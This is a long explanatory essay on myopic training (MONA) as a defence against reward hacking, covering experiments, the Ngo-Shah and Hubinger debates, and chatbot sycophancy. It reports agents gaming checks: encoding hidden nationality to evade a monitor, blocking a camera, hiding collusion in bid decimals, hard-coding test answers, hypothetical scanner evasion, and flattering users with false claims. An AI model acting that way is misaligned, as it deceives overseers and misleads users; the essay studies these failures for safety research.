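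In the April 2025 revision of their paper, Farquhar and colleagues reported that they had accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score in one run, so the agent earned a reward for mentioning nationality. The agent still didn't mention nationality, and ordinary RL still taught it to encode the information in the summary. They think Gemini already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began, and that this tendency shaped which strategies it tried. So the penalty did not cause the agent to hide its reasoning. A developer could get encoded reasoning without training against a monitor, if earlier training has made the model reluctant to state the reasoning openly and later training rewards using that reasoning.

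The accident also limits what the loan experiment can show about approval. If reversing the monitor's score changed so little, the score can't have influenced the agent much, and the good result came mostly from the short horizon. Filan asked why the MONA agent wrote useful summaries, since nothing rewarded it for including the right facts. Lindner answered that the applications were short and the summaries could be any length, so the agent could repeat everything relevant. He expected performance to drop if the agent had to fit a long application into a short summary, in which case the overseer would also need to approve of complete summaries.

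Filan also suggested that a summary might reveal nationality by accident, through some small difference in wording, and that the second step would then reward the agent for detecting it. Lindner agreed that this might happen with stronger training. He thought it most likely in a case like this one, where the hidden message is a single yes or no, and less likely when an agent would have to pass on something complicated.

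### A blocked camera

Two steps are too few to show how the horizon matters, so the third environment is a 4×4 grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole in the corner. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box falling in. The reward is 1 for every box in the hole, minus 0.01 for each step, and an episode can last 50 steps. The hack is to block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

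Farquhar and colleagues computed a policy that does the task as intended, and defined the approval for each position as the reward this policy would go on to collect from there. Blocking the camera earns no extra approval, because the intended policy would not then push in a second box.

With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box as intended. As the horizon grew, it began to hack, first from starting positions where the hack takes few steps and eventually from all of them. It switched to hacking once the horizon was long enough to link blocking the camera to the second reward.

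They then added random noise to the approval, to imitate an overseer who makes mistakes. With noisy approval, the agent often couldn't do the task at the shortest horizons and needed to look further ahead to make up for the bad advice. Even so, Lindner recalled to Filan that there was still a comfortable range, something like five to fifteen steps, in which the agent did the task without hacking. Better approval lowered the bottom of this range but hardly moved the top, which depended on how many steps the hack took. Versions with partly transparent boxes, in which the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, confirmed that the horizon could safely be longer when the hack was more elaborate. A developer who doesn't know what hacks exist can't work out the safe limit in advance and has to guess cautiously.

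Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to accomplish anything, but it hacked less than it did with very noisy approval. This suggests that the agent's safety in this environment came from the short horizon, and that approval mainly helped it do the task.

Random noise is also a benign form of error. Filan pointed out that people's mistakes have a structure, and Lindner agreed that systematic bias could be more of a problem. For Lindner, the question is whether an overseer has a bias that happens to reward preparing for a hack. He expected this to be uncommon, partly because he hoped people would correct a bias once somebody pointed it out, but the experiment did not test this expectation.

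The team also used the grid to help separate two explanations for MONA's success. The short horizon might only make the agent less likely to discover the hack, or it might stop training from reinforcing the hack once discovered. The team took a neural network whose policy was to always hack and trained it with MONA. The network unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it took from scratch. Changing the incentives was therefore enough to remove the hack, at least when the approval was accurate.

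### Six ways to construct approval

Much depends on how the overseer arrives at the approval. Farquhar and colleagues arrange the options roughly from the safest to the least safe, according to how far the approval depends on real or simulated outcomes:

1. The overseer imagines finishing the task personally, and approves of an action if it would help with that. The agent can then learn only steps that the overseer would know how to use.
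2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next. This allows for plans that the overseer could recognise as good but not carry out. The team expects it often to be the right choice.
3. The overseer asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen.
4. The overseer finishes the task in an accurate simulator, or in the real environment, and scores the action by the result.
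5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer scores the action by the result. With a perfect simulator this has much the same incentives as ordinary RL. With an imperfect one, the agent at least can't learn to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, and the overseer calculates the approval from the observed rewards as ordinary RL would. This simply is ordinary RL.

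Problems can start with the third option. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might spot the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly bet that the summary will earn a high reward. They have no reason to report that the reward comes from cheating. The overseer would see a favourable forecast, approve of the summary and reinforce a hack they didn't understand.

An experiment close to the fourth option produced this kind of failure. The team gave each summary to a frozen copy of Gemini, let it make the loan decision, and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent was still optimising only one step, and the frozen copy could not learn to cooperate with it, but the agent learned to convey nationality by tone because a gloomy summary led the frozen copy to reject the applicant. Myopic optimisation had removed the agent's incentive to set things up for its own later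 decisions, but the approval now contained information about the outcome. The team therefore prefers foresight feedback to hindsight feedback, which other researchers recommend as a remedy for flattery.

Filan said the danger arises when the overseer has partial knowledge. An overseer has no reason to approve an action that prepares a hack if they don't see that it does so, or if they understand the hack completely. They go wrong when they foresee the good result without seeing how it comes about. Lindner thought this combination unlikely for a person thinking a plan through, though he accepted that a prediction market could produce it. Filan gave a more ordinary example, in which an agent proposes to set up a company, or start another program, with the task of making a profit. The overseer can correctly predict that the company or program will pursue profit without knowing how. Lindner replied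 that an overseer who approves on those grounds has in effect rewarded the outcome in advance. He said the team had no general answer for how to design approval that avoids this.

### A replication with a learned overseer

The overseer in the camera experiment had access to a correct policy, which no real overseer has. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with one that had to learn. Heath, an independent researcher, first examined the data that the original team had released from their neural-network runs:

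| | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL (released data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval (released data) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval (Heath's run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The figures in the first two rows come from the released files, and Heath did not repeat the long training runs. For the third row, he trained two simple classifiers, one to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and the other whether it would lead to the hack. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities. The agent never hacked, but it also mostly failed to do the task.

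In these very small pilots, Heath trained his agents for between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. An agent that rarely gets one box into the hole is unlikely to get two in, so the absence of hacking may only reflect how little it had learned. Heath acknowledges this and adds that longer training might either restore the agent's competence or bring the hacking back. His results don't show whether an imperfect, learned overseer can keep an agent both safe and useful.

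### From small environments to working agents

Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations but had not achieved them. When they began, language models were too poor at acting as agents for long-horizon training to work well. In an appendix, Farquhar and colleagues describe a more ambitious attempt, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The team expected ordinary RL to teach the agents to collude by taking turns to win at very low prices. The agents tried this, and some hid their price limits in the decimals of their bids, but they always went back to competing. Since the agents never settled on colluding under ordinary RL, the team could not use the auctions to test whether MONA prevents it.

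Agents trained for long tasks provide some indirect evidence. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) tracked two scores while an agent learned a multi-turn coding task. The reward for the whole task, which was the only one used in training, rose by 0.331, while the average score for individual steps fell by 0.097. Ordinary RL can improve the final result while making the steps look worse, as one would expect from the theory behind MONA. The fall does not show that the agent was hacking, because some low-scoring steps, such as reading unfamiliar code, may have been useful in ways the step score missed.

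*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) also provides newer evidence on the hacks that MONA does not address. It trained chatbots against a reward model, once on single replies and once over whole conversations. Both times, the reward model's scores kept rising after performance on a separate evaluation had begun to fall, so a horizon of one reply did not protect the reward model. Some of the tricks were the same in both cases, such as asking the user several questions at once.

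The coding experiment also had a single-step hack, in which an agent writes a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer without solving the problem. Agents sometimes did this, but the penalty for long programs kept them from benefiting. Farquhar and colleagues consider it progress if only single-step hacks remain. Within one step, an agent has fewer ways to interfere with its evaluation and less chance of reaching situations that no person understands, and the developer can keep the step small enough to limit the damage. They call this a pragmatic argument and recommend combining MONA with better methods of evaluation.

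### How large a step, and when to use the method

The argument implies that choosing the size of a step is a safety decision. A step could be one message in a conversation, one request to a website or an hour of work. Lindner advised Filan to study what harm the agent could do in a given time and how well the overseer could judge that much work, then choose the largest step in which the agent can't cause a catastrophe or set up something irreversible. For a highly capable agent, the safe step might be very short, and nobody yet knows how short.

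In a reply to a reader of Farquhar and colleagues' summary of their work, one member of the team suggested that an agent operating a computer could take steps of about a hundred small actions, such as clicks. He would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each step, which seemed safe to him and would prevent many silly errors. For example, if the agent is booking a table and the overseer carelessly approves a click on "Menu", the overseer can see the mistake at the next step and approve going back. The team member expected such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful.

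Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking, and MONA would rule out good strategies that are too surprising for an overseer to approve. The researchers advised improving monitoring first, and wanted to understand the method before anyone needed it.

The MONA researchers expect monitoring to become less reliable once developers also train against it. In their example, an agent whose task is to make money discovers that it can send phishing emails carrying ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code, and the developer penalises the agent. Under ordinary RL, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, because the eventual profit reinforces the compression. Under MONA, compressing the code would bring no extra approval, even if the overseer had never thought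 of that trick. The researchers compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. They therefore make an exception to their advice for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures of some safety property and don't trust the monitor to catch them all. Those developers may need MONA already.

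## The case that myopic training costs ability without removing the danger

Under MONA the overseer has to foresee what an action will lead to, because the agent no longer learns from later rewards. Ngo objected to this burden in his 2020 exchange with Shah, five years before Farquhar and colleagues published MONA. He liked the idea of agents that don't pursue long-term consequences, but doubted that a short training horizon was the way to get them.

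### Any approval can be rewritten as a reward

Suppose an overseer gives each action a in each state s an approval score M(s, a), and a myopic agent always takes the highest-scoring action. Ngo pointed out that, whatever the scores are, a far-sighted agent would behave in exactly the same way under some ordinary reward.

To see why, let Q(s, a) be the return an agent gets if it takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. If the action leads to state s′, then Q is the reward for the action plus the discounted value of the best action a′ available next:

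Q(s, a) = R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′).

This is the Bellman equation. Moving the last term to the other side gives the reward that belongs to any set of Q values. Putting the approval scores in place of Q then gives

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′).

With this reward, M satisfies the Bellman equation. When the scores are bounded and γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so M must be the long-run value of each action. A far-sighted agent therefore picks the action with the highest M, as the myopic agent does.

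Suppose an agent with γ = 0.5 repairs software and is always in one of two states, depending on whether the program in front of it is unfamiliar or familiar. The best approval score is 6 in the unfamiliar state and 10 in the familiar one.

| State | Action | Next state | Approval | Converted reward | Long-run return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | Guess at a fix | Unfamiliar | 5 | 5 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5 |
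| Unfamiliar | Read the code | Familiar | 6 | 6 − 0.5 × 10 = 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 |
| Familiar | Fix a bug | Familiar | 10 | 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 |
| Familiar | Switch to a new program | Unfamiliar | 4 | 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 |

Guessing earns 2 immediately, while reading earns only 1. The far-sighted agent still reads, because it can then earn 5 at every later step. The myopic agent also reads, because 6 is more than 5.

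Ngo also argued in the other direction, that training on approval can reward the same long-term planning as ordinary RL. If the overseer knows the right reward, the ideal approval for an action is its Q value. An agent trained on that approval does well by working out which actions lead to high reward later, as does an agent trained by ordinary RL. *Non-myopia stories*, a later collection of arguments about how AI systems might come to care about the distant future, gives an example. An AI adds one feature to a program per episode, and a human judge scores the feature by guessing how many users it will attract. The AI can score well by simulating the company's future and counting the users, even though each episode ends as soon as the feature is written.

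Shah agreed that if the approval gave no incentive for catastrophe, the converted reward wouldn't either, but he saw no reason to convert it. The approval scores already rank reading above guessing. An agent trained on the converted rewards has to rediscover that ranking by connecting the 1 it earned for reading with the 5s that came afterwards. Ngo agreed that myopic training would do better in this case, but he expected long-horizon training to do better when the overseer could correct earlier judgements, for instance by rating a speech again after seeing how the audience reacted.

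The equivalence shows that a suitable reward exists, but not that anyone would think of it. In the example, guessing and switching both leave the agent with an unfamiliar program, yet they earn 2 and 1 respectively, so these are not simply rewards for reaching a good state. Calculating the reward also requires finding the highest approval available in the next state, which is hard when the next action could be any email the agent might write. Shah's argument about small errors concerns the rewards that people actually write down, so the equivalence does not refute it.

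Ngo also noted that the equivalence fails if the agent can interfere with its own training. An agent that can raise its feedback at certain steps will learn to seek out those steps under ordinary RL, but not under myopic training. He thought this mattered little, because no agent would find a way to rewrite its training code unless it already had that goal. In the apple-gathering experiment by Uesato and colleagues, agents under ordinary RL did learn to tamper by trial and error, but they only had to push a block to do so.

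### A manipulated forecast

Ngo's argument about manipulation uses the example of an AI that writes bestselling novels. To leave it no room to manipulate anyone, its developers let it write only one paragraph at a time, and an overseer approves each paragraph before the AI writes the next. To judge whether an opening paragraph will lead to a bestseller, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book. Suppose the AI is planning a good novel that also contains persuasive propaganda in favour of AI. An overseer who imagines the book accurately is exposed to the propaganda too. If it sways them even slightly, they rate the opening a little higher, and training reinforces the planning that produced it.

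Perhaps the overseer could foresee that the book will contain propaganda without imagining its wording. Ngo replied that the propaganda may be part of what makes the book sell, and the overseer can't tell whether it is without working out its effect on readers. Forecasts too vague to persuade anybody are also too vague for the overseer to reward plans that depend on detail. For example, an overseer training an agent to build a rocket would have to see why the agent needs particular nuts and bolts months before it uses them. Ngo thought engineering depends more on exact details than persuasion does, so he expected that any overseer with enough foresight to train a competitive agent would also have enough to be manipulated.

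Filan put the book example to Lindner in 2025. Lindner accepted that a manipulative policy could be the best available policy under MONA, but thought training was much less likely to find it, because the example starts with an AI that already plans far ahead and already wants to manipulate people. Filan then described a case without such an AI. A system that makes chemicals happens upon one that is mildly intoxicating. The overseer imagines taking it, feeling good and approving of it, and so approves of it now. Each slightly stronger version then gets slightly more approval. Lindner gave no reason why this couldn't happen in the story. He thought the main question was how often an action that looks good now also happens to prepare a hack. He also suggested that a person who saw a simulation of themselves taking the chemical and approving of it would be more suspicious than a person who had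 already taken it.

The camera experiment by Farquhar and colleagues is relevant to the rocket argument. The approval was accurate enough to teach the agent the whole task, but it gave no extra credit for blocking the camera because it came from a policy that never did so. Foresight can therefore cover honest plans in detail without covering dishonest ones. However, that policy could already do the task, and Ngo's worry was about tasks the overseer could not do.

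### Judging an email before the reply

Ngo's objection about ability applies when, for example, an agent sends an email and nobody can tell how good it was until the reply comes. In ordinary RL, the overseer can give a reward of 0 at first and a high or low reward when the reply arrives, and the training algorithm credits the later reward to the email. At γ = 0, the algorithm ignores the later reward when it evaluates the email, so the overseer has to decide how good the email is when the agent sends it.

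Ngo concluded that an overseer in myopic training would have to understand in advance every method the agent was supposed to learn, and be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps by a wide margin. Ordinary RL only needs an overseer who can recognise a good result. He expected most such training to take place in simulation, where letting an agent finish a task takes few resources. After release, developers could still reward an agent for the results of actions it took a week or a month earlier.

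Shah's reply that somebody must predict the long-term effects is strongest for plans that last years or decades, and Ngo agreed with him there. The email is a harder case for Shah, because the overseer could wait a day and see its effect. He proposed making the overseer stronger. In AI safety via debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and Shah suggested treating the judge and one debater together as the overseer of the other debater. An agent trained this way could do better than any person while remaining weaker than its overseer. It could also find strategies that were new to the overseer, provided the overseer would have reached them eventually. Ngo thought this kind of research was important, but didn't see why the stronger overseer should give approval when it could give rewards.

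Ngo allowed that an agent that only proposes ideas, such as scientific theories, loses less from immediate judgement than one that acts in the world. Lindner's optimism rests on much the same kind of work. He told Filan that his students often propose research ideas that he recognises as great but would not have had himself, so an agent trained on his approval might become a much better researcher than he is.

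### Waiting for the outcome

Shah also suggested a compromise in which the overseer lets the agent finish the task, reviews everything that happened, and then rates each action separately. Ngo called this *semi-myopia*. The algorithm is still myopic, since each action is reinforced only by its own rating, but the overseer has read the reply before rating the email.

This recovers much of the lost ability, and Ngo thought it worth exploring, but it also brings back the problem that the short horizon was meant to solve. Suppose an agent's first ten actions mislead the overseer into thinking that the final situation is excellent. Looking back, the overseer approves of all ten because they led there, so training reinforces them. Ordinary RL with a high reward at the end would reinforce them too, with the algorithm assigning the credit instead of the overseer.

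Shah conceded that a developer who worries about manipulation over a certain number of actions shouldn't let the agent take that many before anyone evaluates them. Ngo replied that Shah then couldn't use semi-myopia to show that myopic agents would be competitive. A loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues supports Ngo here. When they based approval on a frozen model's decisions, the agent went back to conveying nationality despite its myopic training. Semi-myopia might still be useful over short stretches, where the overseer sees the next few results and the agent has little time to arrange them.

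By the end of the exchange, Ngo and Shah still disagreed about whether a capable overseer would judge actions mainly by their predicted results. Ngo thought it would, and concluded that the overseer might as well look at the actual results.

They also disagreed about whether approval helps an overseer catch mistakes. Ngo argued that an overseer who can spot a power grab when approving actions can also spot and penalise it under ordinary RL. He thought myopic training at most forces people to pay attention. Shah believed that people judge actions better than they assign rewards, and cited an earlier study of people training agents. Ngo objected that the study covered tasks where people already knew what the agent should do. He would rather add some myopic supervision to training that is mostly long-horizon.

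### Can a powerful objective be myopic?

The following year, other researchers raised a broader objection to Evan Hubinger's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), where "prosaic" means using current machine-learning methods. Hubinger proposed looking for a type of agent that can do everything people want from advanced AI but never has a reason to deceive them. His best guess was an agent that cares only about its next action, not that action's long-term consequences. He was describing the trained system, whereas Ngo and Shah had mostly argued about the training.

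Yudkowsky replied with the example of an AI that designs a system of molecular machines, which must then work in the physical world for hours or days. Designing it is a far-sighted task, whatever the AI looks like inside. The commenter TekhneMakre restated this as a kind of conservation law, which Yudkowsky endorsed: if an AI's plans succeed in bringing about specific distant consequences, the AI must have reasoned about distant consequences. Turner later gave the example of two roads to a shop, either of which may be closed. Anyone who always gets there must have a plan that changes with the closures. A plan that reliably changes the world must work despite many more obstacles, possibly including the designers trying to shut the AI down.

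Another commenter, dxu, asked, "What if any sufficiently powerful objective is non-myopic?" On this view, an AI trained to imitate a far-sighted process either fails to learn the planning that made the process useful or learns it along with whatever made the process dangerous.

Hubinger agreed that the system would have to reason about distant consequences, but thought that what matters is the purpose of that reasoning. He imagined a system whose only goal is to give the answer that a trusted process would give. His example was HCH, a hypothetical arrangement in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies in turn. A system imitating HCH would think about next year whenever those people would, but would not be trying to influence what happens then. It would deceive people only if HCH would. Developers would train an imitation because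 running HCH itself would be far too slow. Hubinger suspected that HCH was too weak for the most important tasks, and suggested stronger objectives that he thought a myopic system could also pursue safely.

Ngo asked why a system trained to imitate HCH wouldn't end up with HCH's long-term goals, since it has to do the long-term planning anyway. Hubinger agreed that training on imitation alone would probably not produce the agent he had described. His plan also needed tools for looking inside a model to check what kind of agent it was, and he guessed that building them would be the hardest part. Yudkowsky expected the imitations to be imperfect, and thought that imperfect imitations doing vast amounts of work would kill everyone.

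Much of this dispute arises because the critics use "myopic" to describe the task, while Hubinger uses it to describe the goal. Both sides accept that important tasks need far-sighted reasoning. They disagree about whether a system can do such reasoning without acquiring far-sighted goals, and setting γ = 0 doesn't settle that question. In his report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith thinks that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to care about what happens after the episode ends. He thinks this applies even to short episodes if they are meant to induce long-term optimisation, so approval based on distant consequences could carry the same risk. But he also argues that much useful work can be trained over short timescales, without long-term goals. If so, a developer could avoid part of the dilemma by choosing work of that kind.

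### What approval would fail to reinforce

AlphaGo's Move 37 is the standard example of what myopic training might lose. Ngo argued that ordinary RL needed only a program that could determine who had won, whereas training the same system on approval would have needed somebody who understood the advantage of each move before AlphaGo learned to play it. He thought this would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades. Farquhar and colleagues accept that Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to achieve with MONA. An overseer who sees nothing special in a move gives it no more approval than an ordinary one, so training does not favour it.

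Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the example is weaker than it looks. When Lee Sedol returned to the table after AlphaGo had played the move, he thought hard about it rather than treating it as a blunder. Commentators found the move unusual but seemed to understand its purpose once they saw it. Filan suspects a top professional of the time might have rated it highly, though a strong amateur would not have.

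He finds better examples in the openings that Go programs have discovered. Some of these moves look bad even to a person who studies them, and make sense only after several replies turn out worse than expected. Even then, looking about ten moves ahead is often enough to understand them, in a game that typically lasts about 200. If that is typical of other fields, an overseer who can explore a little ahead would miss far fewer good strategies than one who judges at a glance. But exploring ahead with a strong program also ties the overseer's approval more closely to real outcomes, which brings the same risk as semi-myopia. That risk is small in Go because nobody can misstate who won.

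Filan proposed measuring the loss by training a Go program myopically, using approval from a program that plays like a good amateur, and seeing how far the new program could surpass its overseer. Lindner thought it might become significantly superhuman, because people can evaluate moves much better than they can invent them, but he expected that it would never learn some exceptionally good moves. He hoped MONA would be good enough for work such as automating alignment research, but did not claim that it could match the best result of ordinary RL with a correct reward.

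### How large is the cost?

The experiments don't settle how much myopic training reduces ability. MONA did well in the coding and loan tasks, but Farquhar and colleagues had built both so that maximising the reward would lead to bad behaviour. To measure the loss, researchers would need tasks where the reward is right and good strategies are hard to foresee. The apple-gathering experiment is a little closer to such a test. Its best approval-trained agents earned about 7% less than agents trained on true rewards, though the approval came from a very well-informed overseer.

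Chatbots provide larger-scale evidence, since ordinary preference training is already close to MONA and has produced very useful systems. However, a person can read a whole reply before rating it and can see much of its value in the text. Ngo's objection applies to agents whose actions have benefits that come later, and the success of chatbots is little evidence about those agents.

Ngo said he would view myopic training more favourably if long-term credit assignment turned out to be a major bottleneck. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) gives some support for that concern. It considers an agent that can request several pieces of information about a patient before choosing what to do. With outcome-only training, the agent's reward is the value of its final choice minus a penalty for each request. If it makes four requests and chooses correctly, the reward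 doesn't show which answer mattered, or whether the agent was just lucky. Training may then favour an agent that chooses after one question, or one that escalates many cases without collecting the findings to justify it, because either habit can raise the average reward.

This supports Shah's point that judging separate steps saves the agent difficult work. It is weaker support for cutting the horizon, because a developer can reward separate steps and still train the agent to maximise their sum. Lindner told Filan that people who give reasoning models step-by-step rewards typically do this. He had also seen MONA agents learn more efficiently in some experiments, because they found good first steps sooner and then explored from there. But collecting approval is expensive, and he didn't think anyone had settled which effect was larger.

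Even a modest loss of ability could matter if competing developers can avoid it. Quintin Pope told Hubinger that if a leading laboratory adopted a method with worse results, few others would follow. Hubinger answered that alignment is an important part of what counts as a good result in practical uses. Pope replied that, over a wide range of ability, extra capability would still bring more benefit than extra alignment. He doubted that many developers would voluntarily adopt a myopic training objective if it reduced ability by much.

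## The case that immediate feedback misses what people want

Short-horizon feedback can also go wrong with a chatbot that writes one reply at a time without planning ahead. People usually rate a reply before they have acted on it, so the rating reflects how good the advice sounds. Suppose a shopper asks which of three televisions has 8K resolution, and none does. The honest answer is disappointing, and saying falsely that two of them do earns a better rating because the shopper discovers the truth only after the television arrives. Training on such ratings reinforces the false answer. It also reinforces flattery, because people enjoy agreement immediately and suffer the effects of a bad decision later.

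### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

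The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the company's choice of feedback: "we focused too much on short-term feedback". It added that OpenAI had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second account, which is more specific, said the update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and other features. OpenAI believed these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

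The new version did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of them tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users were happy, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial relied on much the same kind of evidence as the new reward, users' immediate reactions, so it was unlikely to expose a fault in that reward.

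The episode is good evidence that immediate approval can mislead a developer with hundreds of millions of users. It doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up data, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The company promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Why more ratings would not help

Collecting more ratings may not prevent sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealised version of preference training, in which the reward model learns from unlimited comparisons and the optimisation is exact. Sycophancy can still grow in this setting, because the comparisons themselves favour agreement and a more accurate reward model reproduces that preference more accurately. Developers could subtract a penalty for agreement if they had a reliable way to detect it, but the paper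 leaves open whether this would sacrifice other benefits of preference training.

Replacing human raters with AI judges may not solve the problem either. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that automated grading rules can also amplify agreement if they treat supportiveness as validating the user or avoiding conflict.

Clicks and time spent have a similar weakness. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest is hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. If the guest had finished a bowl of salad instead, refilling it might have been right.

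Their model divides a person into an impulsive self and a considered self, and treats the considered self's preferences as what the person really wants. Each item on the platform appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, and the person then moves on to the next item without thinking about whether to stop. The considered self gets an average value v from each item while its interest lasts. After each item its interest continues with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. If the person uses the platform at all, the average session length T and the considered self's average gain S are

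T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In each formula, the first term covers the period when the considered self is interested. The second covers the time afterwards, when only impulse keeps the person there. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | p | q | Average session (items) | Gain to the considered self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
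| Holds interest for longer | 0 | 0.89 | 9 | 9 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still to put down | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |

A platform that measures only session lengths can't distinguish the second row from the third. Another million sessions would make the estimate of 9 more precise, but wouldn't show whether people were glad to have stayed. If p rises any further, the considered self expects to lose by visiting and stays away. The platform therefore records a steady rise in engagement until the person suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the content that produces the longest sessions always leaves the person with no gain.

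This is a theoretical model of content feeds, and nobody has shown that thumbs-up ratings of chatbots follow the same formulas. The model does show that a longer optimisation horizon doesn't solve the problem by itself. A platform that maximises the length of a whole session looks further ahead than one that maximises the next click, but impulse can drive both behaviours. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest combining behavioural data with even small amounts of other evidence about the kind of content people consume.

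### Letting the evaluator see what happened

Another remedy is to delay the judgement until the evaluator knows how the advice turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation) with chatbots that gave advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses.

In the shopping task, the chatbot has a table with the prices and eight features of three products. The user has a requirement, such as 8K resolution, but can't see the features and has to ask the chatbot about them. The user then buys one product or nothing. The utility is 0 if the user buys nothing and −1 if the product doesn't meet the requirement. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the user paid, so paying $1,250 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,000 scores 0.8.

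It would be slow, and ethically difficult, to let real people suffer the results of bad advice. The researchers therefore had a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, play the user and simulate the outcomes:

1. The simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision.
2. The simulation reveals part of the outcome, such as whether the product meets the requirement. The researchers call this partial hindsight. In another version, called oracle hindsight, it reveals everything.
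3. The model compares two such interactions and says which was better. The chatbot learns from 10,000 of these comparisons per task.

Training on immediate feedback used the same procedure without the second step. The full method depends on keeping the simulated outcome separate from the chatbot's claims, so that a false claim that persuades the user to buy the television doesn't change what the simulation shows about the screen.

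| Training of the shopping chatbot (Llama-2-7B) | Satisfaction, from −1 to 1 | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback, PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, PPO, with a weaker simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Immediate feedback, DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Partial hindsight, DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |

PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm in which a reward model scores new replies as the chatbot writes them, while DPO learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons. Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell, and PPO caused more harm than DPO. The weaker simulator, the chatbot's own underlying model, predicted outcomes less accurately, but hindsight still brought most of the benefit.

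Liang and colleagues then tested two shopping chatbots on 200 people. Each participant questioned one chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service out of 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Participants gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
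| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before learning the outcome, although one gave much worse advice. Their first ratings of that chatbot did not correlate significantly with how well their decisions served them. This is direct evidence that immediate ratings can fail to detect bad advice, at least when people can't check the facts.

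Liang and colleagues also derive how much the evaluator could be missing. Let γ be the discount that the user applies to their own future, and suppose the evaluator sees N steps of consequences. The difference in value between two courses of action, judged on those N steps, then differs from the true difference by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 at N = 0, about 3.1 at N = 10 and about 0.05 at N = 50. The result assumes that the evaluator values the visible consequences correctly.

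The shopping task suits hindsight unusually well because the important consequence is a single fact that comes to light soon after a single decision. People who bought nothing learned nothing more, so they might not criticise a chatbot that had talked them out of a good purchase. Language models also supplied all the feedback used in training. Liang and colleagues accept that decisions with long, complicated effects would need more elaborate simulations.

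### Comparing whole conversations

With hindsight feedback, the evaluator judges later, but the optimisation horizon need not be longer. Other researchers lengthen the horizon by asking which of two complete conversations went better. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that lacks the information to answer a question well and could either answer anyway or ask the user for details. A rater can hardly choose between the two without seeing the user's reply and how the chatbot uses it.

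Their main algorithm needs no numerical score for a conversation. It looks for the policy that does best against its toughest rival:

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all rivals π′, of P(π preferred to π′).

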